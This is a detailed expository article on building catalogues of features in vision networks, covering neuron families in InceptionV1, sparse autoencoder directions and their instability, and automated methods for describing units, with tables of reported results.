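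Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that some families are concentrated in a single branch. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that compare colour with black and white are in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were placed at random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 400 million (32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248). In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480, and the corresponding probability is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

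These probabilities rule out chance but not every other explanation. Both branches use larger filters than their neighbours, and large filters may suit curves. Voss and colleagues reply that filter size alone cannot explain why the branch in mixed3a specialises in colour and the one in mixed3b in curves, since the two layers detect similar things at the same scale. The calculation also assumes that the people who labelled neurons "curve-related" were not influenced by the branches.

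The pattern recurs in other networks. When a network's first layers have two branches, one tends to specialise in black-and-white edges and the other in colour, even if researchers change the design or the training photographs. In networks without branches in these layers, Voss and colleagues analysed which neurons in the first two layers connect strongly to each other. The largest division was between colour and black and white, and the next appeared to be between fine and coarse patterns. This suggested that a network with four branches would also specialise by how fine the pattern is, and a small one they built seemed to do so. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports more specialised branches in InceptionV1's later layers, using learned features instead of neurons.

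The branch evidence supports broad groups, such as everything related to curves. To test narrower families, Olah and colleagues trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and looked at which features it learned. In mixed3b, it learned versions of several families that they had already found in InceptionV1, including detectors of curves, boundaries and parting fur. The match supports the original families because the design required only the rotated copies, not any particular features. Nobody tuned the network, so it classified pictures very badly, and a better-trained one might have learned somewhat different features.

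The group of position detectors in the vision transformers does not depend on the exact threshold used to define it. The researchers used 0.05 but obtained similar results with a range of other thresholds, because position detectors scored clearly higher than other features.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some families. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) study networks whose output changes in a regular way, or not at all, when the input is transformed. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, they prove that the weights of such a network can be chosen so that every layer also changes in a regular way, without altering what the network computes. The proof requires that the network's function largely determines its weights, which earlier work has established for many networks. The result fits the mirrored pairs in InceptionV1's middle layers,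 since mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label. It explains the rotated families less well, because photographs are mostly upright and a classifier has little need to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one.

Other evidence suggests that some family boundaries reflect the cataloguer's choices. The guide has a family of "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different directions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that a sparse autoencoder divided one of them into two ordinary curve detectors and a weaker double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank further when the autoencoder had to use fewer features at a time, which suggests that this neuron is a mixture of two members of the curve family. Membership can also be a matter of degree. Some colour neurons respond to a range of hues from yellow to red, so a cataloguer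 who gives each neuron a single hue has to choose one. A neuron that looks like a rotated copy of another may also be wired slightly differently, which a shared description would hide.

Families whose members differ by a measurable transformation, such as curves and colour contrasts, are therefore probably real. Researchers can check them by transforming images, as they did with the curve detectors. Groups that share only a name can't be tested this way, so a cataloguer who copies a description from one member to the next is guessing.

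### Sorting the fruit fly's visual system

Biologists face a similar task when they catalogue an animal's neurons. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes the right optic lobe, one of the brain's two main visual regions, of a male fruit fly. The researchers used electron microscopy to map the lobe's neurons and their connections, then sorted about 53,000 neurons into 732 types using shape, connections, signalling chemicals and expert judgement. Anatomists had been cataloguing these cells for more than a century, yet about half of the types needed new names.

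The fair comparison is between the fly's 732 types and the 1,056 InceptionV1 neurons in the guide, because the fly needs separate cells to examine different parts of its field of view, whereas each filter appears only once in the guide. The average of 72 neurons per fly type therefore makes the fly's catalogue look more compressed, by comparison, than it is. Sorting the InceptionV1 neurons into families is a further step.

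The fly researchers could check a neuron's shape against its connections and its chemistry. An artificial neuron has no shape or chemistry, so cataloguers have to rely on its responses and its weights. But they can run as many pictures through the network as they like, while a fly's wiring diagram does not record what any cell responds to. To help others find out what the fly's cells respond to, the fly researchers also shared a large collection of genetically modified flies that let experimenters target particular types of neuron.

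## What to list: neurons or learned directions

A list of all 480 neurons in mixed3b covers the layer's entire output, but it has no entry for a feature the network represents with a combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. Fur excites the first neuron, wheels excite the second, and water excites both equally. A catalogue of the neurons has two accurate entries, "fur or water" and "wheels or water", but none for water alone. When both neurons fire, a reader of the catalogue can't tell whether the picture shows water or a dog beside a bicycle.

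The alternative is to list directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can give water its own entry. But a network's directions, unlike its neurons, don't come in a ready-made list. Someone has to decide how many to look for, and training the same SAE twice produces two different lists.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

An SAE takes a layer's activations at one position, a list of numbers *x*, and approximates them as

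*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, *d*ᵢ is the *i*th direction on the list, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active that direction is. The SAE calculates each *f*ᵢ(*x*) much as a neuron calculates its activation. Training adjusts the weights and the directions together to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the approximation *x̂*. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the directions, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each activation by the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ of its direction prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

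In the example with two neurons, suppose both have an activation of 1. The SAE can reproduce this exactly with the fur and wheel directions, each at activity 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single water direction, halfway between the two, at activity 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an SAE that has a direction for water. But the penalty is also lower for water when the picture shows a dog beside a bicycle, so the SAE will wrongly use the water direction there, and the method depends on such pictures being rare.

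The idea behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is older than its use on neural networks. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), research in the late 1990s established that natural signals can be represented efficiently by combining a few patterns from a set with more patterns than the signal has dimensions. An SAE's expansion factor is its number of directions divided by the number of neurons. Some SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep only the *k* most active directions at each position, which lets the researcher set the number of active directions directly.

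### A return to InceptionV1

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the five layers that the illustrated guide covers. She sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph and trained each SAE on about 5 billion activations. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so she sampled positions with large activations more often to save computing time. The SAEs therefore trained on fewer small activations and may describe them less well.

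Gorton tested for the missing curve detectors with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had. Some of the SAE's directions closely matched the known neurons, and others filled the gaps. This is good evidence that the newly found detectors are not an accident of the SAE's training, because it had learned only from photographs.

The double-curve neuron, number 359 in mixed3b, was harder to resolve. Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve direction was an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with larger values of the penalty λ. The double-curve direction shrank each time, while the two single-curve directions grew stronger. She may well be right, but the result also means that the catalogue entry for this neuron depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

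The unclassified neuron 44 of conv2d1 contributes to several learned directions. It is the largest contributor to direction 196, which detects a brightness gradient. Gorton checked such directions using photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, so the descriptions do not rest only on the strongest examples. She presented the work as an early report and thought her examples were typical, but she did not measure how many directions were as clear.

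### Counting the entries

The table shows how the catalogue of early vision would grow with Gorton's expansion factors. The neuron counts come from the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list.

| Layer | Neurons | Expansion factor | Entries for the whole layer | Neurons Gorton used | Entries for those neurons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 | 64 | 256 |
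| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 | 192 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 128 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 8 | 3,840 | 96 | 768 |
| All | 1,056 | | 7,040 | 544 | 2,944 |

At twelve minutes per entry, 1,056 neurons take about 210 hours and 7,040 directions take about 1,400.

The last two columns are smaller because Gorton trained on only one branch of each of the last two layers, again to save computing time. She expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filters suited it best, but when she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, she found that many features did not. The direction most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and others had almost none. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result still holds. But an SAE that covers one branch can miss or mix features that span several, and the 2,944 entries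 are not a full catalogue of these layers.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* therefore applied SAEs to each of the next five layers as a whole, mixed4a to mixed4e, with an expansion factor of 16. These layers have 2,896 neurons, so the SAEs had about 46,000 directions. The paper discusses examples of these directions but does not attempt to describe them all.

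### Why the list has no natural length

Researchers choose very different expansion factors. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six vision transformers to measure how well people understand the results. Five of the transformers represent each image patch with 768 numbers, and the researchers gave each of these 7,680 directions. *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), provides SAEs for a version of CLIP that also uses 768 numbers, but these have 49,152 directions per layer. A catalogue of all twelve layers would have 589,824 entries, and someone who spent twelve minutes on each would need about 59 working years.

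If a layer had a fixed stock of features, a large enough SAE would find them all and a larger one would find nothing more. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested this on language models with SAEs of different sizes. One test moved directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar direction already there, but others improved the approximation when added, so the smaller SAE had missed something. The other test trained a second SAE on the directions of a large SAE. Many of these directions turned out to be combinations of directions from a smaller SAE, so the directions in the longer list are not all indivisible either.

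Researchers call this division into narrower directions feature splitting. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports a direction in mixed4d for dogs with fluffy white fur. A smaller SAE might represent such a dog with separate directions for dogs, white and fluffiness. Both lists would be accurate, and the better one depends on whether the reader is interested in dogs generally or in this kind of dog. Leask suggests choosing the SAE size that suits the task, unless researchers find a different method that does identify basic units. The tests were on language models, so splitting may be more or less common in vision models, but nothing in the method prevents it there.

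In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) assume that a layer has a suitable number of concepts at a chosen level of detail. If the SAE has fewer directions than that, it must either omit concepts or combine several in one direction. If it has more, some directions will stay unused or several will represent the same concept. This helps explain why adding directions can fix one fault and introduce another. But someone must still choose the level of detail before the argument applies.

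### Unused directions

Many entries in a list may also need no description, because some directions are "dead", meaning they never become active. The number of dead directions varies widely. Joseph and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on CLIP's class token, an extra slot in which the transformer gathers a summary of the whole picture. Only 4.3 per cent of the 49,152 directions (about 2,100) were ever active in the first layer, compared with 82 per cent in the ninth and almost all in the last. The researchers attribute the increase to the summary forming gradually across the layers, which leaves the class token with little information in the early ones.

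The training method also affects the count. When Joseph and colleagues used SAEs that keep the 64 most active directions, about 23,000 directions in the first layer were active, or 47 per cent. The catalogue would need eleven times as many entries as before, even though the network, layer and nominal length were the same.

Researchers can prevent most dead directions. In the SAEs that Colin and colleagues trained, between 0 and 2.5 per cent were dead. A list with few dead directions can still be the wrong length, because training may have filled the spare places with finer divisions or near-duplicates. A direction that looks dead may still be useful, because one that detects something very rare will look dead until the sample includes a picture of it.

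### Families that any number of directions can cover

Some kinds of feature may have no definite number. A curve can have any orientation, and a set of ten, twenty or forty detectors can cover the full circle.

The sparsity penalty favours finer division in such cases. Suppose two directions on the list are separated by an angle φ, and the activations for an intermediate curve lie halfway between them. (φ is the angle between combinations of neurons, not between the orientations of the curves.) The SAE can describe the intermediate curve with both directions, at a penalty of λ/cos(φ/2) per unit of activation, or with a new direction, at a penalty of λ. The penalty for using both is 15 per cent higher when they are 60 degrees apart, 4 per cent higher at 30 degrees and 1 per cent higher at 15 degrees. This difference shrinks quickly as the angle narrows but never reaches zero. An SAE with spare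 places can therefore keep dividing a family, as long as those places would not be more useful for other features.

This makes the discovery of the missing curve detectors harder to interpret. Perhaps InceptionV1 has a definite number of them, some of which were hidden in combinations of neurons. Or perhaps it represents orientation continuously, and the SAE divided the range into a number of parts that depended on its size and penalty. Gorton's drawings show that the new directions respond to curves in the gaps, which fits both accounts. Training SAEs of several sizes on the same layer and counting the curve detectors in each would help decide between them. If the number kept rising with the size of the SAE, the continuous account would be more likely.

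Later layers may have similar families. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* plots the directions of mixed4b and mixed4c on a flat map, where the directions for animals form a ring around the rest. This is only a hint, because flattening hundreds of dimensions into two can produce shapes that don't exist in the original space.

A cataloguer can describe a family of curve detectors once, with orientation as a parameter, as the InceptionV1 guide did for neurons. The entry then stays the same whether an SAE finds ten curve directions or forty. This works only if someone recognises the family, because an SAE's output does not show which directions belong together.

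### Two training runs, two lists

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights also affects the result. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each of their six networks with a different seed. They counted a direction as recurring if its cosine similarity with some direction in the second list exceeded 0.5, where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. The table gives the results, along with the share of dead directions and R², the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained to classify photographs, SigLIP was trained similarly to CLIP, and DINOv3 was trained similarly to DINOv2.

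| Network | R² | Dead directions | Directions that recur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-S | 0.71 | 1.0% | 64.6% |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| CLIP | 0.73 | 2.5% | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.0% | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 0.80 | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.0% | 50.7% |

If another team repeated the work on CLIP with a new seed, about 3,800 of the 7,680 entries would have no counterpart. A good approximation does not guarantee a repeatable list, since DINOv3 has a higher R² than ViT-B but a much lower recurrence rate.

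The test for recurrence is also lenient, since a cosine of 0.5 allows an angle of 60 degrees between matching directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that close, so the matches are not due to chance, but detectors of two neighbouring orientations might count as a match. Several directions on the first list can also match a single direction on the second. The share of directions that would keep the same description is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

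Directions that don't recur can still be meaningful. Colin and colleagues showed people examples of a direction and asked them to click where it would be active in a new picture. They scored the clicks from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. Counting only the recurring directions changed each network's median score by at most 0.033 (CLIP's fell from 0.797 to 0.764), so people found the other directions about as easy to locate. This fits the idea that two SAEs can divide the same activations in different but equally understandable ways. A reader therefore can't identify the directions that don't recur by how sensible they look.

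### What the SAE leaves out

One advantage of listing neurons is that together they reproduce their layer exactly, whereas the six SAEs of Colin and colleagues leave out between 10 and 29 per cent of the variation. A catalogue based on those SAEs has no entries for whatever is in the remainder, so a feature missing from the catalogue may still be present in the network.

An SAE can reproduce more of the variation if it uses more directions at once, but its descriptions then become unwieldy. In one set of SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP, most reproduce about 98 per cent of the variation, but in eight of the twelve layers they use more than 1,500 active directions for an average patch. CLIP represents each patch with only 768 numbers, so the description has about twice as many terms as what it describes. An SAE with a stronger penalty used 89 directions per patch in the eleventh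 layer and reproduced 72 per cent of the variation. Colin and colleagues allowed only 38 directions per patch.

It isn't clear how many directions should be active for each patch. Joseph and colleagues found that CLIP needed far more than language models usually do. They suggest several reasons, including that a picture may contain more information than text and that CLIP divides it into only about 50 patches. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can contain an edge, several colours, a texture and part of an object. Directions still mixed unrelated things when the researchers allowed 64 or 128 to be active at a time, so they think the limit may have been too low.

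R² can overstate how much useful information an SAE loses, because not all variation matters to the network. When Joseph and colleagues replaced some of CLIP's activations with the SAE's approximation, CLIP's error on a classification task fell slightly. This happened even in the last layer, where the SAE had dropped 16 per cent of the variation in the class token. Some of what the SAE removed may have been noise, although the researchers say they do not know why the error fell.

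### Are directions clearer than neurons?

The main argument for the extra work is that directions should be easier to understand than neurons, but the evidence conflicts. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) reported no systematic difference between neurons and SAE directions. Its automatic score estimates how often a person who has seen examples of a unit could tell which of two new pictures activates it. In the hand-annotation study's blind comparison, however, raters scored directions higher than neurons in every layer of three vision transformers.

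The 2024 experiment left little room for an SAE to improve on neurons, which explains part of the conflict. Most of the experiment concerned one branch of mixed4b in InceptionV1, where neurons already scored 91.2 per cent on average. InceptionV1 had the highest average of the 835 networks in the study, and even the clearest units in most networks scored only about 95 per cent. With an SAE, the scores stayed between about 90 and 92 per cent.

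Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, where the neurons averaged 85.4 per cent. SAEs with ten times as many directions as the layer has neurons scored between 89.2 and 92.2 per cent. The SAE with the weakest penalty, which had 233 directions active at a time, scored lowest. With 99 active, the score was 91.6 per cent, and reducing the number further added little. SAEs therefore improved on the neurons by the same automatic measure where the neurons were less clear, though this result comes from a single layer.

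The kind of network may also matter. Neurons in a convolutional network set negative values to zero, which makes training more likely to align features with single neurons. A transformer doesn't do this to the list of numbers it carries from layer to layer, so the individual numbers may be less meaningful. Colin and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on convolutional networks, which found that superposition affects some networks more than others and that testing only neurons can hide these differences. Their 2026 study used only SAE directions, so it does not compare them with neurons.

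The studies also measured different things. The hand annotators judged whether the strongest examples had something in common, and they could see which patches were responsible. The 2024 score uses whole pictures and averages a channel's activation over all positions, so it may understate the clarity of a unit that detects something small. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages the similarity of every pair of pictures in a large collection, giving more weight to pictures that excite the unit strongly. A unit scores close to 1 if everything that excites it looks alike.

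Scoring directions by how similar their pictures are favours long lists. A direction for fluffy white dogs will score higher than one for dogs, because fluffy white dogs look more alike, even though each direction has a single meaning. Splitting features that were already clear can therefore raise an SAE's average score. The 2024 score also depends on the similarity of pictures, so some of the gain in ResNet-50 could have come from narrower directions rather than from separating mixed ones. Comparing directions only with neurons that fire equally often would remove part of this bias.

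The evidence favours listing learned directions in transformers and in layers whose neurons are hard to understand. In layers whose neurons are already clear, such as most of InceptionV1's early vision layers, an SAE is more useful for studying the neurons that the guide could not sort than for replacing the whole list.

### Mixtures among the busiest directions

Averages can also hide a problem with the entries that matter most. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs trained on language models and asked how much each direction contributes to the total activity. On input *x*, the share of direction *i* is

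ρᵢ(*x*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|

and its average over many inputs is its dominance. The SAEs had between 4,000 and 128,000 directions. If all 4,000 directions in the smallest contributed equally, any ten would account for 0.25 per cent of the activity. In fact the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8 per cent across the SAEs, and in some for more than 30 per cent.

The dominant directions were systematically harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates of other directions. An ordinary average weights every direction equally, so thousands of clear but rarely used directions can hide a few unclear ones that take part in almost every explanation. Zhang and Wang call this hidden polysemanticity and propose weighting each direction's score by its dominance. The Circuits researchers weighted the responses of 3b:379 by activation for similar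 reasons.

The same pattern may not hold for images, but the human experiments on vision transformers would not have revealed it if it did, because Colin and colleagues did not test directions that were active on more than 10 per cent of patches. This removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per network. These were at most about 2 per cent of a list, but they were the directions that fire most often. A catalogue has to describe them too, and it makes sense to spend extra time on them.

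A catalogue of directions also needs information that a catalogue of neurons does not. Anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can find "neuron 379 in mixed3b", but finding "direction 196" also requires the SAE that produced it. The cataloguer should publish that SAE and state its size, penalty and R². Each entry should record how often the direction is active, how much it contributes, and whether it recurred when the cataloguer trained the SAE again.

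## Writing descriptions automatically

Describing all of CLIP's learned directions by hand would take decades, so a full catalogue is feasible only if a program writes the entries. The earliest programs compared each unit with pictures that people had labelled in advance. Later ones pick words from a list, write captions for the pictures that activate a unit, or run experiments on it. They take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several minutes per unit.

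### Matching units to labelled concepts

The method in *Network Dissection* (2017) uses Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked where many colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes appear. The program runs every picture through the network and records each neuron's activation at every position. It then finds the level *T* that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, so that *P*(*a* > *T*) = 0.005. The positions above *T*, enlarged to the size of the picture, form the neuron's mask. For each concept, the program calculates

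IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

Here *M*(*x*) is the mask on picture *x*, *L*(*x*) is the area labelled with the concept, and the sums run over all the pictures. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A concept counts as a match if its score is above 0.04, according to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

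An IoU threshold of 0.04 is easy to meet for small concepts. If the mask and the concept each cover 0.5 per cent of all pixels, only about 8 per cent of the mask has to fall on the concept. Chance alone would give an IoU of about 0.0025, so the label does reflect a real association, but most of the neuron's strongest activity can lie elsewhere. The threshold is too high for large concepts, because a mask covering 0.5 per cent of pixels can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than about 12.5 per cent, even if the neuron detects it perfectly. The mask also leaves out most of a neuron's activity. The curve detector 3b:379 fires on 11 per cent of patches, so keeping only the top 0.5 per cent would discard about 95 per cent of its firings.

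The method needs no extra training, and researchers can compare its scores across networks. Its main weakness is the fixed list of concepts. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), warns that a unit will score badly if the concept it matches is missing from Broden.

Such a unit may also receive a plausible but wrong label. The InceptionV1 guide compared its own families with this method's labels. Neuron 372 in mixed3b matched "cat" best but seemed to detect left-oriented whiskers. Whiskers lie on or near a cat, so the two areas overlap. Anyone who trusted the label would conclude that the network recognises cats by its fifth layer. Other neurons in mixed3b looked like detectors of curves or boundaries, but the method matched them weakly to objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect.

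Several later methods combine labels, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Compositional Explanations searches for a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", that matches a polysemantic neuron better than either label alone. Another version splits the neuron's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each, so that the entry also covers weak responses. INVERT builds its formulas from labels for whole pictures, which are much easier to collect than marked pixels.

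Formulas make an entry more flexible but not necessarily more accurate. A list of 1,000 labels gives 499,500 pairs joined by OR, so some pairs will fit a neuron well by luck. If "whiskers" is not on the list, the best formula may instead name several animals that have them.

### Matching units to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled pictures by using CLIP, which can score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP scores each word in a list against each picture in a large unlabelled set. The program also records the neuron's activation on each picture, then chooses the word whose scores best match the pictures that excite the neuron.

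CLIP only has to process the pictures and words once, so labelling each further neuron takes very little extra computation. Oikarinen and Weng labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes, more than ten times faster than earlier methods. If these were the network's first layer and the outputs of its four main stages, they contain 3,904 neurons, which works out to about 0.06 seconds per neuron.

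For neurons in the network's last layer, the descriptions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. This is an unusually easy test, because each of these neurons stands for one category and the correct description is known. The correct descriptions for neurons in hidden layers are not known, and the evidence there consists of examples and a survey of human raters.

Users can supply any list of words, but the program can't choose a description that isn't on it. The default list contains the 20,000 most common English words, so the program could label neuron 372 "whiskers" but couldn't specify which way the whiskers point.

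A single word also cannot adequately describe a polysemantic unit. Linear explanations describe such a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. This sum predicts an activation of 3 for a picture of a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both, whereas "dog OR cat" predicts the same activation for all three. The method gets the concepts either from a dataset's category labels or from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

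Oikarinen and colleagues paid people to judge the output of the most popular methods on two vision networks. Linear explanations were rated best overall, ahead of newer methods that use language models. The study measured how well a description tracked activation across all pictures, which suits methods that predict how strongly a unit activates. Even so, the result suggests that a fluent sentence may describe a unit less accurately than a short weighted sum of concepts.

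### Writing captions

A program can also write its own description. MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), looks at the image regions where a neuron is most active and searches for the text *d* with the highest pointwise mutual information with those regions *E*:

PMI = log [*p*(*d* | *E*) / *p*(*d*)]

The numerator is the probability of the description given these regions, and the denominator is its probability for regions in general. Suppose "an object" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.08 in general, while "a dog's ear" has 0.02 and 0.0005. "An object" is the more likely description, but its ratio is only 1.25, compared with 40 for "a dog's ear". Dividing by *p*(*d*) therefore prevents the program from writing the same generic phrase for every neuron.

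MILAN's descriptions agreed closely with human-written ones across several network designs and tasks. But its captioning model has to be trained on neurons that people have described, and it may do less well on neurons unlike those. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) also find that MILAN's descriptions tend to be too specific and to miss broad concepts.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), a method that avoids the training step. An existing model captions the pictures that excite a neuron most, along with crops from them, and a language model merges the captions into candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws each candidate, and DnD keeps the one whose pictures excite the neuron most. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute some of the method's failures to the crops. A small crop can be hard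 to recognise, which leads to vague captions such as "various perched creatures".

### Which pictures to show

All captioning methods depend on the pictures they start from. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested the choice of pictures on SAE directions for computer-generated faces, microscope slides of tissue, and satellite images. They showed the language model GPT-4.1 pictures that did and did not activate a direction and asked it for a label. They then checked how well the label predicted which new pictures would activate the direction. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent; guessing would score about 50.

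| Pictures shown | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Number of examples** | | | |
| 1 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 24 | 60.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| **Strength of activation** | | | |
| Above the best cut-off for that dataset | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Strongest only | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| **Inactive pictures for contrast** | | | |
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
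| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated to differ only in the feature | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Most of the benefit of extra examples comes from the first eight. The most strongly activating examples, which most methods rely on, were a poor choice for tissue and satellite images. One direction for pale, weakly stained tissue was most active on empty slides, which are also pale. For these two datasets, sampling at random from roughly the upper half of the positive activations worked better. The faces had fewer such outliers, and the best cut-off for them was the 80th percentile.

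Contrasting pictures generated to differ only in the feature improved the labels for faces, where a program can remove a pair of glasses and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. They made the labels worse for the other datasets. It isn't clear, for example, what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Real pictures chosen for their similarity to pictures that activate the feature produced worse labels than using no contrasting pictures.

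Meissen and colleagues tested the procedure on directions trained to detect known facial attributes. The generated labels scored 85.2 per cent, and the correct labels scored 88.2 per cent. The procedure can therefore name a clear feature almost as well as possible. Much of the shortfall in the table may come from directions that have no simple name.

Marking where a unit is active also helps. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that overlaying a heat map on each unit's five strongest examples typically raised F1 by about 0.2, although this is an early result.

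### Agents and repeated guesses

Like a human cataloguer, a program that captions dataset examples can confuse a feature for dogs with a feature for lawns if the dogs in the examples stand on lawns. If the program can also make new pictures, it can test the feature with pictures of a dog on a beach and a lawn without a dog.

The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), introduced in 2024, gives a language model tools to investigate and describe a unit. In the version that *AnyBottle* (2026) uses to label concepts, the model can request the dataset images that activate the unit most strongly, generate pictures from text, edit pictures, and measure the unit's activation on any of them. It writes a short program for each experiment, reads the results and revises its hypothesis. After 25 rounds, it has to stop and give a description and a short label. *Automated Detection of Visual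 Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a related system that also lets the model reuse results from earlier experiments.

An agent that edits images can run something close to a controlled experiment by changing one object and leaving the rest of the scene alone. But the agent chooses which experiments to run, so two runs of the agent may test different things. Linear explanations also outperformed MAIA, among other methods, in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues.

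LINE follows a fixed routine instead. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet categories, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the scores to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. LINE repeats these steps for ten rounds. The language model then proposes one more concept that summarises the top three, and the program returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

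Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks, four convolutional and two transformers. They used the benchmark from *CoSy* (2024), which generates pictures of each label and calculates AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. They also measured the correlation between the neuron's activation on real photographs and how well the label fits each photograph.

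| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting categories only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE already had more than half of its AUC lead over CLIP-Dissect before the language model proposed anything. Its starting categories come from ImageNet, on which three of the networks were trained, whereas CLIP-Dissect had to use its list of common words. The language model proposed the winning label for about a quarter of the neurons. Its proposals also had an advantage in this test, because LINE and the benchmark used the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's AUC fell to 0.93, which was still the best result. A software bug lowered DnD's scores on the two transformers, though Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that fixing it would close the gap.

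The correlations are very low for every method, and the rounds barely improve them. A label can therefore name something that strongly excites a neuron and still be of little use for predicting how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs.

LINE took between 381 and 534 seconds per neuron on data-centre processors, thousands of times longer than CLIP-Dissect. In a detailed breakdown, generating the images took 88 per cent of the time. The method also fails when the image generator can't depict the concept, which is likely for abstract ideas and specialised material such as medical scans.

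### Activating a feature on a blank picture

The methods so far look for pictures that activate a unit. Steering reverses this by activating the unit directly and observing what changes. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, applied it to Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two systems in which a vision network passes what it has extracted from a picture to a language model. They gave each system a plain white picture and added one SAE direction *d*ᵢ to the vision network's activations *h* at every position:

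*h* → *h* + α*d*ᵢ

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added. They then asked the language model to describe the highlighted element in the picture. Since the picture is blank, any specific answer should come from the added direction.

On their own, these steered descriptions were worse than captions based on the five strongest pictures. For a middle layer of Gemma 3, pictures generated from the steered descriptions activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for captions based on pictures with heat maps. Steering while also showing the language model those pictures raised the figure to 83.8 per cent. The corresponding figures for InternVL3 were 65.5, 77.5 and 83.3 per cent.

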